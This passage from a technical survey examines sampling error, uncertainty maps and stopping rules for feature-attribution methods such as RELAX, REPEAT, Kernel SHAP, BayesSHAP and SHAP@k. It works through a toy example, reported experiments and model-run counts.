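Pairing each mask with its complement can raise or lower the variance of the difference between two parts' scores. In the three-patch game, separating patches 3 and 1 takes 33 draws without pairing and 8 with it. On a 7 × 7 grid, pairing doubles the variance of the difference if the similarity is close to additive in the visible cells. Without pairing, the errors of any two cells in the normalised average then have a correlation of about one half, so much of the error cancels in the difference. With pairing, a high similarity for one mask goes with a low similarity for its complement, and the correlation falls to about zero. Kernel SHAP avoids this problem because its regression removes the additive part, which RELAX's average does not.

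RELAX would therefore benefit more from a regression. The masks can serve as control variates, since each cell's expected value is known to be p and using it requires no model runs. With on-off masks, the best control variate based on $M_i$ alone has the coefficient $m_i$, and the normalised average has practically the same effect. In the three-patch game, adding the visibility of the other two patches reduces the large-sample variance of patch 1's score to a fifth of the normalised average's. For 49 cells and 3,000 masks, estimating the additional coefficients would add only about 3 percent to the variance. The unweighted regression in *Kernel Banzhaf* uses the same idea. Once the regression has removed the additive part, complementary masks help under the same condition as in Kernel SHAP.

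Avoiding repeated masks would have almost no effect on the variance, because repeats are so rare. With p = 1/2, the chance that 3,000 random 7 × 7 grids include any repeat is less than one in a hundred million.

Quasi-random sequences replace independent draws with points that cover the range of possibilities more evenly. They work best for smooth functions with few important inputs, so a balanced design is better suited to on-off masks with 49 cells. A Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus ones whose columns are all uncorrelated, yields 64 masks in which every cell is visible 32 times and every two cells are visible together 16 times. If the similarity is additive, these masks give the exact Banzhaf values. Adding their 64 complements also cancels all pairwise interactions. Flipping the same random selection of cells in every mask of a set keeps the estimate unbiased when the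 similarity has other forms. 3,000 masks are enough for 23 such sets of 128, and the spread between the sets gives a standard error.

Learned explanations do not use random masks when explaining an input. Goldwasser and Hooker mention FastSHAP, which trains a neural network to predict Shapley values directly and works well if the training data are large and diverse. The trained network always gives the same answer for a given input, so it has no sampling variance, but its errors are a bias that repeating the explanation does not reveal. A network that learns to produce a mask for each image has the same drawback, and it also estimates something other than the RELAX score unless its training objective is built around $\mathbb{E}[s\,M_i]$.

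## What an uncertainty map measures

RELAX returns a map of importance scores for each image and a second map of what Wickstrøm and colleagues call the uncertainty of those scores. REPEAT and a Bayesian version of Kernel SHAP also give an uncertainty for every score, but the three methods measure different things.

In the three-patch game, $v$ has a standard deviation of 0.135 among the masks that keep patch 1. This spread is a property of the game, so more draws measure it more precisely but do not reduce it. The standard error of the patch's score does shrink as N grows. A third measure is how often a run would class the patch as important, for instance by giving it a score above the average of the map. The exact normalised score of patch 1 is 0.605 and the average over the three patches is 0.62, so a run that classes it as important is wrong.

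| Draws N | Spread of $v$ when patch 1 is visible | Standard error of its score | Chance that it counts as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.135 | 0.035 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.019 | 1% |
| 300 | 0.135 | 0.011 | below 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.135 | 0.0035 | practically 0 |

The chances come from a normal approximation. As N grows, each part's chance tends to 0 or 1, unless its exact score equals the threshold.

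### The uncertainty in RELAX

RELAX measures the spread. Wickstrøm and colleagues define the uncertainty of part $i$ as

$$U_i=\mathbb{E}\big[(s-R_i)^2M_i\big],$$

and estimate it by averaging $(s-\hat R_i)^2M_i$ over the N masks. They argue that hiding an informative part makes the similarity drop by varying amounts, so a large variation suggests an uncertain explanation. But the factor $M_i$ is zero whenever a mask fully hides the part, so the formula leaves out the very masks that this argument is about.

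The result depends heavily on which version of the score stands in the formula. With on-off masks and any centre $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-c)^2M_i\big]=p\,\sigma_i^2+p\,(m_i-c)^2,$$

where $m_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are again the mean and variance of the similarity among the masks that keep part $i$. The normalised average converges to $m_i$, which makes the last term vanish. The plain average converges to $p\,m_i$, which is far from every similarity it is compared with.

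For patch 3, the four coalitions that contain it have the values 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 and 0.83. Centring on the plain average, 0.325, gives an uncertainty of about 0.058, while centring on the normalised average, 0.65, gives 0.0054. The choice also changes how the patches rank. Patch 1 has an uncertainty of 0.055 with the plain average, which is lower than patch 3's, but 0.0091 with the normalised average, which is higher. With the plain average, about 91 percent of patch 3's uncertainty comes from a term proportional to its squared score.

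The one-pass algorithm centres on the normalised average and divides by the sum of the mask values minus one instead of by N. For on-off masks it therefore returns the ordinary sample variance of the similarities, 0.0108 for patch 3 and 0.0182 for patch 1. Wickstrøm and colleagues report that the one-pass and two-pass versions gave nearly the same uncertainty on 50 photographs, but the printed formulas would give different results. For similarities with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the one-pass version converges to 0.0025 and the printed two-pass formula to about 0.081.

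Dividing the one-pass uncertainty by the sum of the mask values at that part and taking the square root gives a standard error with no further model runs. After 3,000 draws, this is 0.0027 for patch 3 and 0.0035 for patch 1. With RELAX's soft masks, the estimate is somewhat conservative, exceeding the true standard error by about 18 percent if the mask value has little influence on the similarity.

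### Why important objects look certain

Wickstrøm and colleagues discuss example photographs in which a bird or an elephant in the foreground has high importance and low uncertainty. Much of this pattern follows from the formula, though they read it as confidence that the object matters.

Suppose the similarity is additive, so that each visible part $j$ adds a fixed amount $a_j$. Among the on-off masks that keep part $i$, its own contribution is always present and cannot vary. The remaining variance is

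$$\sigma_i^2=p(1-p)\sum_{j\ne i}a_j^2 .$$

The part with the largest effect therefore has the smallest uncertainty, whatever the number of masks. Without the 0.24 bonus, patch 3 is the only one that matters in the three-patch game, and its uncertainty is exactly zero. Patches 1 and 2 have no effect, but their uncertainty is 0.002 because patch 3 is visible in only some of the masks that show them.

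The same formula may explain why RELAX's uncertainty maps are almost uniform. On a 7 × 7 grid, every cell's uncertainty includes the effects of the other 48 cells. A cell responsible for a tenth of the total variance has an uncertainty only 10 percent below that of a cell with no effect.

### Filtering out uncertain pixels

U-RELAX keeps a pixel's importance if its value in the uncertainty map is below a threshold, and sets the importance to zero otherwise. The threshold is γ times the mean or median uncertainty of the image. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the median with γ = 1, which removes about half the pixels of every image. Running more masks would not restore these pixels, because the threshold is relative to the image's own uncertainty and the spread that the map measures does not shrink as masks are added.

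They scored the filtered maps on monotonicity, which measures whether high-scoring pixels matter more to a classifier's predictions, and on how well the maps match annotated objects. The table shows monotonicity with two classifiers and the relevance rank on PASCAL VOC (the share of top-scoring pixels inside the objects). SwAV, like SimCLR, is an extractor trained without labels. All figures are percentages.

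| Extractor | Monotonicity, AlexNet | Monotonicity, VGG13 | Relevance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 18.3 → 23.6 | 24.0 → 29.3 | 70.2 → 64.7 |
| SimCLR | 20.2 → 22.9 | 28.3 → 26.1 | 69.8 → 63.3 |
| SwAV | 21.3 → 18.3 | 24.0 → 18.7 | 69.1 → 59.5 |

With AlexNet, filtering raised monotonicity for two of the three extractors, including SimCLR. With VGG13, it lowered SimCLR's score. Two vision transformers, one trained with labels and one without, gained more, rising from 17.7 to 24.9 and from 15.4 to 23.7. The classifier in these tests is not the extractor that the map explains, so a higher score means the map highlights pixels that another network relies on.

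Localisation fell for all three extractors in the table. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest this is because the filter removes uncertain pixels near the borders of objects. Pointing-game scores fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, since the filter usually keeps the highest-scoring pixel. Wickstrøm and colleagues also asked 13 people to pick the best of six explanations for each of ten photographs. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes and U-RELAX got 29.

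The filter is also very sensitive to γ, as expected when uncertainty maps are nearly uniform. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 reduced the monotonicity for SimCLR from 22.9 to 12.8 percent. Even where filtering helps, the gain is weak evidence that it removes errors. If the similarity is close to additive, a filter on the spread keeps the parts with the strongest effects, so it could sharpen even a map with no sampling error.

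### How REPEAT defines certainty

In REPEAT, Wickstrøm and colleagues criticise RELAX for measuring uncertainty in a pixel's score rather than in whether the pixel is important. If every score above 2 counts as important, two pixels with scores of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 are both clearly important, but RELAX would assign the second a higher uncertainty. The argument assumes that the ± figures are standard errors, which RELAX's uncertainty is not, but the distinction between an uncertain score and an uncertain classification is still useful.

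REPEAT works as follows.

1. Run RELAX K = 10 times on the same image, with fresh masks each time.
2. In each run k, set the threshold to the average score of that map. Let $I_i(k)$ be 1 if pixel $i$ reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not.
3. Divide the pixel's score in that run by the highest score in the map. Call this relative importance $W_i(k)$.
4. Compute the importance and the uncertainty as

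$$\bar p_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}I_i(k)\,W_i(k),\qquad \bar U_i=\bar p_i\,(1-\bar p_i).$$

The threshold is the map's own average, so some pixels always count as important, even in an image where nothing stands out. Wickstrøm and colleagues compared this threshold with three others from image processing and found localisation scores between 0.704 and 0.708 for all four.

Without the weights $W_i$, $\bar p_i$ would be the share of runs in which the pixel counts as important, and $\bar U_i$ would be the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the pixel's chance of counting as important. If that chance is 5 percent per run, there is a 60 percent probability that the pixel never counts as important in ten runs, and REPEAT then assigns it an uncertainty of zero. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but the chance itself depends on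 the number of masks in each run.

Because of the weights, $\bar U_i$ does not depend only on the chance that a pixel reaches the threshold. A pixel that reaches the threshold in all ten runs with a relative importance of 0.5 has $\bar p_i=0.5$ and $\bar U_i=0.25$, the highest possible uncertainty, although the runs agree completely. A pixel with the same relative importance that reaches the threshold in only five runs has $\bar p_i=0.25$ and $\bar U_i=0.1875$, so REPEAT assigns less uncertainty to the pixel on which the runs disagree.

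This rarely matters when RELAX is the base method. The large constant in every RELAX score is otherwise a nuisance, but here it keeps the weights close to 1. In the example map of Wickstrøm and colleagues, scores lie between 0.79 and 0.81, so relative importance is almost always above 0.97, and a pixel that always reaches the threshold has an uncertainty below 0.03.

Shapley values contain no such constant. If four cells have exact Shapley values of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, the second cell is above the threshold of 0.15. That cell's relative importance is 0.5, so REPEAT would give it the maximum uncertainty even if every run returned the exact values. Leaving the weights out of $\bar U_i$ and using them only to rank the pixels would solve the problem.

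### Fewer masks and more uncertainty

Wickstrøm and colleagues justify using only about 1,000 masks per run partly with a new error bound and partly by comparing REPEAT to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Ensembles work best when their members differ, and using fewer masks increases the error in each run, which makes the ten maps more diverse.

Diversity helps an ensemble because averaging cancels errors that the members do not share. Using fewer masks does not add any new information about the image, however. It adds sampling noise, and REPEAT reports that noise as uncertainty about the pixel. Suppose a pixel's exact score is 0.001 above the threshold, and the difference between score and threshold has a standard error of 0.001 with 1,000 masks. Leaving out the weights, the uncertainty is then:

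| Masks per run | Chance of reaching the threshold | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 69% | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 16,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The pixel, the image and the model are the same in every row. A REPEAT uncertainty therefore means little without the number of masks used to compute it, and maps made with different numbers of masks are not comparable.

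It also describes the reliability of a single run, while the user has ten. Averaging the ten RELAX maps first would reduce the standard error to about 0.0003, and the averaged score would have a 99.9 percent probability of being above the threshold. The value 0.13 therefore greatly overstates the doubt about whether the pixel is truly above average.

Another drawback of thresholding is that it turns a change from 0.799 to 0.801 into a change from 0 to almost 1. On PASCAL VOC with a ResNet50, Wickstrøm and colleagues measured a robustness score of 0.01 for RELAX and 0.22 for REPEAT, where lower is better.

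### Experiments with REPEAT

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared REPEAT's uncertainty with that of RELAX and three gradient-based methods, using a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Gradient methods give the same map every time, so they ran each one on ten copies of the image with half of the input randomly removed and took the standard deviation of the resulting maps. This standard deviation measures sensitivity to missing input, which is different from sampling error.

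The sanity check replaces the trained network's weights with random ones and measures how much the entropy of the uncertainty map rises. Explanations of a random network should be less focused, so the entropy should rise. On PASCAL VOC, REPEAT scored 0.48 with the ResNet50 and 0.13 with the transformer. Every other method scored between −0.07 and −0.23, and the results on COCO were similar.

The test shows that REPEAT's map depends on what the network has learned. It may also reflect sampling error indirectly. If all regions affect a random network's output about equally, the gaps between scores are small, and noise determines which pixels reach the threshold. But a map can depend on the trained weights and still give the wrong error for every pixel.

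**Unfamiliar images.** The networks were trained on ordinary photographs, and Wickstrøm and colleagues tested whether higher total uncertainty could identify satellite images from the EuroSAT collection. They fitted two normal distributions to the totals and treated the one with the higher mean as the unfamiliar group. The figures below are AUROC values, which give the probability that an unfamiliar image ranks above a familiar one, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

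| Method | ResNet50, VOC | Transformer, VOC | ResNet50, COCO | Transformer, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.797 | 0.002 | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.782 | 0.001 | 0.823 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| RELAX | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| REPEAT | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.939 |

RELAX's AUROC of 0 means that it separated the two groups perfectly but in the opposite direction, because satellite images had less spread than ordinary photographs. This is plausible because in a picture of evenly textured fields, it may matter little which parts a mask hides. The same explanation fits REPEAT's higher uncertainty, since many pixels in such a picture would have scores close to the average.

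The direction is not reliable for REPEAT either. In a second test, the unfamiliar images came from FashionMNIST, whose 28 × 28 pictures of clothing Wickstrøm and colleagues enlarged to 224 × 224. REPEAT reached at least 0.999 with the ResNet50 but only 0.001 with the transformer. They suspect that the large black backgrounds caused the low score, because the transformer's patches would mark them as unimportant with high confidence. The ResNet50 was given the same backgrounds, so this can be only part of the explanation. Total uncertainty seems to depend on an image's layout, and unfamiliar images can have any layout.

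Total uncertainty was better than total importance at detecting images that an attacker had altered to spoil a model's training. On mixtures of 1,000 clean and altered CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.87, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for total importance.

**Complexity.** The last test measures the entropy of the uncertainty map, on the view that a useful map is uncertain about only a few pixels. On PASCAL VOC with the ResNet50, REPEAT scored 9.97, RELAX 10.82 and the gradient methods 10.41 to 10.52. A map would score 9.97 if it spread its uncertainty evenly over 43 percent of the pixels and had none elsewhere. The score does not depend on whether the uncertainty falls on the right pixels. More masks per run would probably lower the score, because fewer pixels would cross the threshold between runs, and this conflicts with the argument for more diversity.

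**Kernel SHAP as the base method.** REPEAT needs only a method whose maps vary from run to run, so Wickstrøm and colleagues also tried it with Kernel SHAP, applied to the representation through Crabbé and van der Schaar's wrapper. This combination detected satellite images with an AUROC of at least 0.999 for both networks and both photo collections. Its complexity on PASCAL VOC with the ResNet50 was 10.40, or about 65 percent of the pixels. The weights may contribute to this complexity, since they make many clearly important pixels look uncertain, but noisier maps would have the same effect.

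Kernel SHAP's maps were poor in these experiments. On COCO with the ResNet50, Wickstrøm and colleagues measured a localisation score of 0.29 for Kernel SHAP and 0.71 for RELAX, and robustness scores of 1.51 and 0.01. Near-perfect detection is evidently possible with unreliable maps, so it is weak evidence that the uncertainty is accurate for individual pixels. One could test that accuracy directly by using ten runs to predict how often each pixel reaches the threshold, then comparing the prediction with a few hundred new runs. None of the published experiments does this.

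### Bayesian intervals for Kernel SHAP

For Kernel SHAP, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, proposed a method that aims at the sampling error itself. BayesSHAP treats the regression as a statistical model,

$$v(z)=z^{\top}\phi+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\ \sigma^2/\mu(z)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the Shapley kernel. It starts from a prior distribution for the scores and for $\sigma^2$, and updates both with the sampled outputs. The result is a 95 percent credible interval for each score, meaning a range that contains the score with 95 percent probability if the model is right.

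Slack and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. The intervals for the scores shrink to zero as $N$ grows, like a standard error, but the error term does not, because it measures how badly an additive model fits $v$. In the three-patch game, the bonus for seeing all three patches would keep the error term above zero however large $N$ is.

Slack and colleagues tested their intervals by computing them from 100 draws and counting how often they contained the estimates from 10,000 draws. The test covered two tabular datasets, four classes of ImageNet photographs and seven handwritten digits. The share ranged from 87.9 percent for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, to 98.4 percent for the digit 1. In their text they give the lower end as 89.2 percent, overlooking COMPAS. They call the intervals well calibrated, but for COMPAS the intervals miss more than twice as often as they should.

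Part of the shortfall is probably because BayesSHAP divides the sum of squared errors by N without adjusting for the number of coefficients. The ImageNet explanations had 20 image regions, so with 100 draws the estimated variance is about 20 percent too low. Nominal 95 percent intervals should then contain the target about 92 percent of the time. Average coverage over the four ImageNet classes was 91.4 percent.

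The reference values also come from the same estimator, so the test cannot detect errors they share with the estimates being tested. The prior could cause such an error because it pulls every score towards zero. As published, the prior has a fixed strength, while the Shapley kernel gives a coalition of ten out of 20 regions a weight of about one in a million. A hundred such draws would barely move the scores away from zero. The software presumably rescales the weights or samples high-weight coalitions more often, but comparing BayesSHAP with itself would not show whether that is enough.

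Another problem is that $\varepsilon$ is not random. The model gives the same output each time it is run on the same coalition, so only the choice of coalitions is random. In the three-patch game, running all six partial coalitions once determines the Shapley values exactly, yet a noise model with equal variances would still give 0.08 ± 0.14 for patch 1. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (Aanes, 2026) avoids this with bootstrap methods for finite populations, which estimate the variance by resampling the drawn coalitions and account for the error vanishing once every coalition is in the sample. This correction makes no difference on a 49-cell grid, where any sample is a tiny fraction of the coalitions. There, the covariance formula of Mayer and Wüthrich gives a standard error without assuming that the misfit is random noise.

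BayesSHAP needs only a single number for each coalition. Wickstrøm and colleagues used a wrapper that produces this number to run Kernel SHAP on a representation, but they dismiss BayesSHAP and similar methods as not transferable to representations.

### Do the intervals contain the exact values?

Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested intervals against exact Shapley values. They studied models that choose among options described in text and return a probability for each. They divided each input into at most eight parts, each a word or group of words, so they could run the model on every coalition, and used the log-odds of the chosen option as the value function.

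For unbiased Kernel SHAP, nominal 90 percent intervals contained the exact value 90.8 percent of the time with five units and 89.6 percent with eight. The intervals come from the exact covariance formula for an average of independent draws, and these results confirm that they work when the program has the model's full outputs.

They failed when Brom and Li rounded the probabilities to two decimals, as one commercial model does.

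| Nominal 90% intervals, rounded outputs | Portuguese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP | 59.2% | 63.2% |
| BayesSHAP, scores in probabilities | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| BayesSHAP, scores in log-odds | 24.2% | 22.8% |
| Brom and Li's model with pairwise interactions | 63.8% | 71.8% |

A rounded probability of 1.00 means only that the log-odds are above about 5.3. In 84 percent of the Portuguese inputs, at least one unit could be removed without changing a reading of 1.00. Rounding changes $v$, and an interval for sampling error does not account for errors in $v$. More draws would make the problem worse, because the intervals would shrink around the wrong value. The same applies to RELAX and Kernel SHAP on images if black fills distort the similarity.

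Rounding probably does not explain all of BayesSHAP's failure. It changes each output by at most 0.005 on the probability scale, and therefore each Shapley value by at most 0.01, yet two thirds of the intervals missed. Figures for BayesSHAP on unrounded outputs would settle the question, but Brom and Li give none.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's Shapley values over a whole population. Even when correct, these intervals do not measure how much one image's map would change on a second run, because their width reflects how much data the analyst has.

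Inputs with few parts don't need an interval, because their Shapley values can be calculated exactly. On Brom and Li's short texts, the exact calculation took a median of 64 model runs, while Kernel SHAP with 256 pairs of coalitions took 514.

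## Choosing the number of draws for a stable explanation

An explanation is stable if repeated runs on the same input, each with new random masks, lead to the same conclusions. The number of draws needed depends on the conclusion. About a hundred masks can be enough to distinguish an important region of an image from a moderately important one, while ranking all 49 cells of a grid can take tens of thousands.

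Stability is different from accuracy. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical without bringing any score closer to its target.

Robustness to small changes in the input is separate from stability across repeated draws. If the program draws new masks for the altered input, the measured change also includes sampling noise, so an unstable method looks sensitive to the input even if the quantity it estimates barely changes. Using the same masks for both inputs removes most of that noise.

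### The chance of a wrong order

Suppose part A's exact score exceeds part B's by a gap $g$. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation per draw of the estimated difference between them. After N draws, the estimated difference is roughly normal with mean $g$ and standard error $\tau/\sqrt N$. A run ranks the two parts wrongly if that estimate falls below zero, which has probability

$$q=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g\sqrt N}{\tau}\right),$$

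where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Solving for N gives

$$N=\Big(\frac{z\,\tau}{g}\Big)^2,$$

with z = 1.64 for a 5 percent chance of a wrong order and z = 2.33 for 1 percent. Halving the gap quadruples the number of draws. Going from 5 percent to 1 percent only doubles it.

For patches 1 and 3 of the three-patch game, the formula gives these results.

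| Estimator | Gap $g$ | $\tau$ | Chance of a wrong order, 100 draws | Draws for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX, plain average | 0.0225 | 0.386 | 0.28 | 1,593 |
| RELAX, normalised average | 0.045 | 0.129 | 0.0002 | 45 |
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP | 0.09 | 1.336 | 0.25 | 1,193 |
| Original Kernel SHAP | 0.09 | 0.310 | 0.002 | 65 |

Comparing two runs is a weak check. Two independent runs give different orders with probability $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that a single run gives the wrong order. For the plain average with 100 masks, this probability is 40 percent, and when the two runs do give the same order, that order is wrong about one time in eight.

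### What 3,000 masks can separate in a photograph

The earlier example image has similarities that average 0.8, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.05, and a normalised RELAX map that spans 0.02. With RELAX's soft masks, the difference in importance scores between two pixels that share no grid cells has a standard error of about 0.00086 after 3,000 masks. This result depends on the assumed standard deviation.

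| Gap between two pixels, as a share of the map's range | Wrong order, normalised average | Wrong order, plain average | Masks for a 1% chance, normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | practically 0 | 23% | 120 |
| 1/10 | 1% | 44% | 3,000 |
| 1/20 | 12% | 47% | 12,000 |
| 1/48 | 31% | 49% | 69,000 |

The last row shows the gap between neighbours in the ranking if 49 cells had evenly spaced scores. For this image, 3,000 masks are about enough to distinguish regions whose scores differ by a tenth of the range, but far too few to rank all the cells. The plain average would need over 250 times as many masks as the normalised average to be equally reliable.

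### Stopping rules and forecasts

In practice, users know neither the gaps nor the standard deviations, so they have to estimate them during the run. Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard error is a small enough share κ of the range of the scores:

$$\max_i \mathrm{SE}_i<\kappa\,\big(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\big).$$

They suggest κ = 0.01 as an example. The range makes the rule independent of the model's units.

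For unbiased Kernel SHAP, the program can estimate the standard errors directly from the draws. For the original version, Covert and Lee split the draws into batches of $m$ and solve the regression separately for each batch, as well as once for all $N$ draws. They multiply the covariance matrix of the batch estimates by $m/N$ to approximate that of the final estimate, which takes no extra model runs.

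The batch size is a compromise. A regression with 48 free coefficients is disproportionately noisy on small samples, so batches of 100 would make the standard errors about 40 percent too large, by the usual formula for regressions on random data. Batches of 500 would reduce the excess to about 5 percent, but 3,000 draws make only six such batches, and a standard deviation calculated from six values is uncertain by about 30 percent.

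Because the variance falls as 1/N, the same quantities give a forecast. If the largest standard error is currently a share ρ of the range after N draws, the total number required is about

$$\hat N=N\Big(\frac{\rho}{\kappa}\Big)^2 .$$

For example, if the largest standard error is 3 percent of the range after 1,000 draws, reaching 1 percent takes about 9,000 draws in total. The photograph in the previous example has a standard error of 0.0011 per pixel after 3,000 masks, or 5.5 percent of its range, so it would need about 91,000 masks to reach 1 percent.

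Covert and Lee compared the number of draws they had forecast with the number actually needed, for Kernel SHAP on census data and for two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Early forecasts varied widely and were too high on average, but both problems diminished with more draws. Part of the upward bias probably comes from taking the largest of several noisy standard errors, which is often an overestimate.

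The rule controls the error of the scores but not the order of the features, which can require a very different number of draws. In the three-patch game, the original Kernel SHAP needs about 40,000 draws to satisfy the rule with κ = 0.01, but only 65 to rank patches 1 and 3 correctly in 99 percent of runs. With many features, the scores can satisfy the rule while the order is still unreliable. If 49 cells have evenly spaced Shapley values and standard errors of 1 percent of the range, each pair of neighbours in the ranking has a 7 percent chance of being in the wrong order, so on average about three of the 48 pairs would be wrong.

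The rule also fails if all parts matter equally. The range of the estimates is then entirely noise and shrinks at the same rate as the standard errors. For 49 cells, the range stays at about 4.5 standard errors, so the forecast is always about 500 times the number of draws already made. A sensible program therefore also has a maximum number of draws or an absolute tolerance, such as 0.001.

### Many inputs at once

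The *shapr* package for R and Python (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) can draw coalitions iteratively and detect convergence. It estimates Shapley values for many predictions at a time. The matrix that turns coalition values into scores depends only on the coalitions drawn, so the same set can be used for every input.

Sharing coalitions across inputs saves computation but correlates the errors in their explanations. If the model responds to similar inputs in similar ways, an unlucky set of coalitions distorts their scores in the same direction. Averaging the scores over inputs then removes less noise than it would with separate draws for each input.

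A stopping rule for many inputs also has to combine their error ratios. Stopping when the median ratio meets the threshold leaves up to half of the inputs above it. Waiting until every input meets the threshold can take far longer, particularly if the model barely reacts to one input and that input's scores have almost no range.

Bootstrapping is a convenient way to estimate the standard errors. The program resamples the coalitions it has already evaluated, with replacement, solves the regression again, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error without further model runs. Under paired sampling, the program has to resample whole pairs, because a coalition and its complement are not independent. Each resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct draws, so the method needs well more draws than coefficients.

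Jullum and colleagues also describe a correction that reduces the number of coalitions needed. On a 7 × 7 grid with 3,000 draws, Kernel SHAP draws each single-cell coalition about seven times on average, but the count varies by nearly 40 percent. The regression normally uses this count as the coalition's weight, while the corrected version uses a weight calculated from the sampling probabilities. In the experiments they cite, combining this correction with paired sampling matched the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with 5 to 50 percent as many coalitions.

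### Certifying the top features

Sometimes a user needs to know which features matter most, but not their exact Shapley values. For example, US lenders who reject a loan application have to tell the applicant the main reasons. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule for finding the k features with the highest Shapley values.

The rule works with a confidence interval for each feature.

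1. Sort the features by their current estimates and split them into the top k and the rest.
2. Among the top k, find the feature whose interval reaches lowest. Among the rest, find the one whose interval reaches highest.
3. Stop if the second interval extends above the bottom of the first by at most a tolerance ε. Otherwise, draw more coalitions.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every feature in the resulting set has an exact score at most ε below the true k-th highest score. A feature that scores far above the others can keep a wide interval, because it clearly belongs in the set.

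The saving is larger for methods that estimate each feature separately. Permutation sampling, which Kariyappa and colleagues call SamplingSHAP, can limit new model runs to the two features from step 2. Kernel SHAP cannot do this because every draw contributes to all scores.

They tested both versions on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and $\delta=10^{-6}$. The table gives the average number of model runs. "Kernel SHAP" is the ordinary version, which continues until every interval is at most ε wide.

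| Dataset | Features | Kernel SHAP | KernelSHAP@k | SamplingSHAP@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 221,114 | 27,632 | 27,982 |
| HELOC | 23 | 59,230 | 12,986 | 9,221 |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 14,485 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 3,184 |

The comparison omits exact calculation. Kariyappa and colleagues replace hidden features with those of a single reference applicant, so exact calculation needs one model run per coalition. With 11 features, that is 2,048 runs, fewer than any of the compared methods used. With 15 features, it is 32,768, slightly fewer than ordinary Kernel SHAP used.

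The guarantee is also weaker than the stated δ. The intervals rely on the normal approximation, so for 61 features and $\delta=10^{-6}$ they extend about 5.6 standard errors in each direction. If the standard error comes from only ten estimates, they need to extend about 19, based on Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. The proof also divides δ among the features but does not account for checking the rule repeatedly during the run. This omission matters little here, since even a thousand checks would raise the bound only to 1 in 1,000.

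Comparing separate intervals takes more masks than necessary when errors are correlated. With RELAX's normalised average, the intervals for patches 1 and 3 stop overlapping when the gap between the estimates exceeds a multiple of the sum of their standard errors. A test on the difference uses the same multiple of the difference's standard error, which is much smaller because most of the error is common to both patches. This test needs about a seventh as many masks. For the original Kernel SHAP, it needs about three quarters as many.

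SHAP@k does not certify the order within the top k. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest applying it repeatedly, for the top 1, the top 2 and so on, but did not test this. One can also directly test the difference between each feature and the next in the ranking. If all d − 1 of these differences have the right sign, the whole ranking is correct. Allowing each test a failure probability of δ/(d − 1) keeps the total failure probability to at most δ. For 49 cells and δ = 0.05, this raises z from 1.64 to 3.08 and multiplies the number of draws by 3.5, though the size of the smallest difference usually affects the number of draws far more.

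### Counting the model runs

When hidden features take values from other inputs, the total number of model runs is the number of coalitions times the number of these background inputs times the number of repeats. For each sampled coalition, the program inserts the visible features into every background input, runs the model on each result and averages the predictions. ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP*, the documentation of the R package *kernelshap*, describes this procedure.

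| Setting | Coalitions or masks | Background inputs | Repeats | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |
| REPEAT | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, 49 features, SHAP library default | 2,146 | 1 | 1 | 2,146 |
| The same with 100 background inputs | 2,146 | 100 | 1 | 214,600 |
| The same with ten repeats | 2,146 | 100 | 10 | 2,146,000 |

Averaging over the whole background for every coalition is often inefficient. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance per draw that comes from the choice of coalition, and $\omega^2$ the additional variance from using one random background input instead of the average over all B background inputs. With T model runs, full averaging allows only T/B coalitions and gives a variance of $B\sigma^2/T$. A single random background input per coalition gives $(\sigma^2+\omega^2)/T$, which is better unless $\omega^2$ exceeds $(B-1)\sigma^2$.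 With 100 background inputs and equal variances, using a single input reduces the variance by a factor of 50. For a nearly additive model, however, the original Kernel SHAP has almost no error from the choice of coalition, and full averaging can give the lower variance.

Covert and Lee used this idea for two methods that explain a model over a whole dataset. They drew one random example per coalition instead of averaging over the dataset, which made convergence much faster. The averaging versions were too slow to run to completion.

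The choice of background can make explanations unstable. Two analysts who each pick 100 random rows of the training data define slightly different value functions, so their Shapley values differ even if they sample unlimited coalitions. Repeating the explanation with a fixed background does not reveal this error.

Image methods that fill hidden parts with zeros need one model run per mask, and REPEAT needs 3.3 times as many runs as RELAX. Averaging REPEAT's ten RELAX maps would give a standard error 45 percent lower than that of a single RELAX map made with 3,000 masks. Converting each map to important and unimportant pixels before averaging loses part of that improvement.

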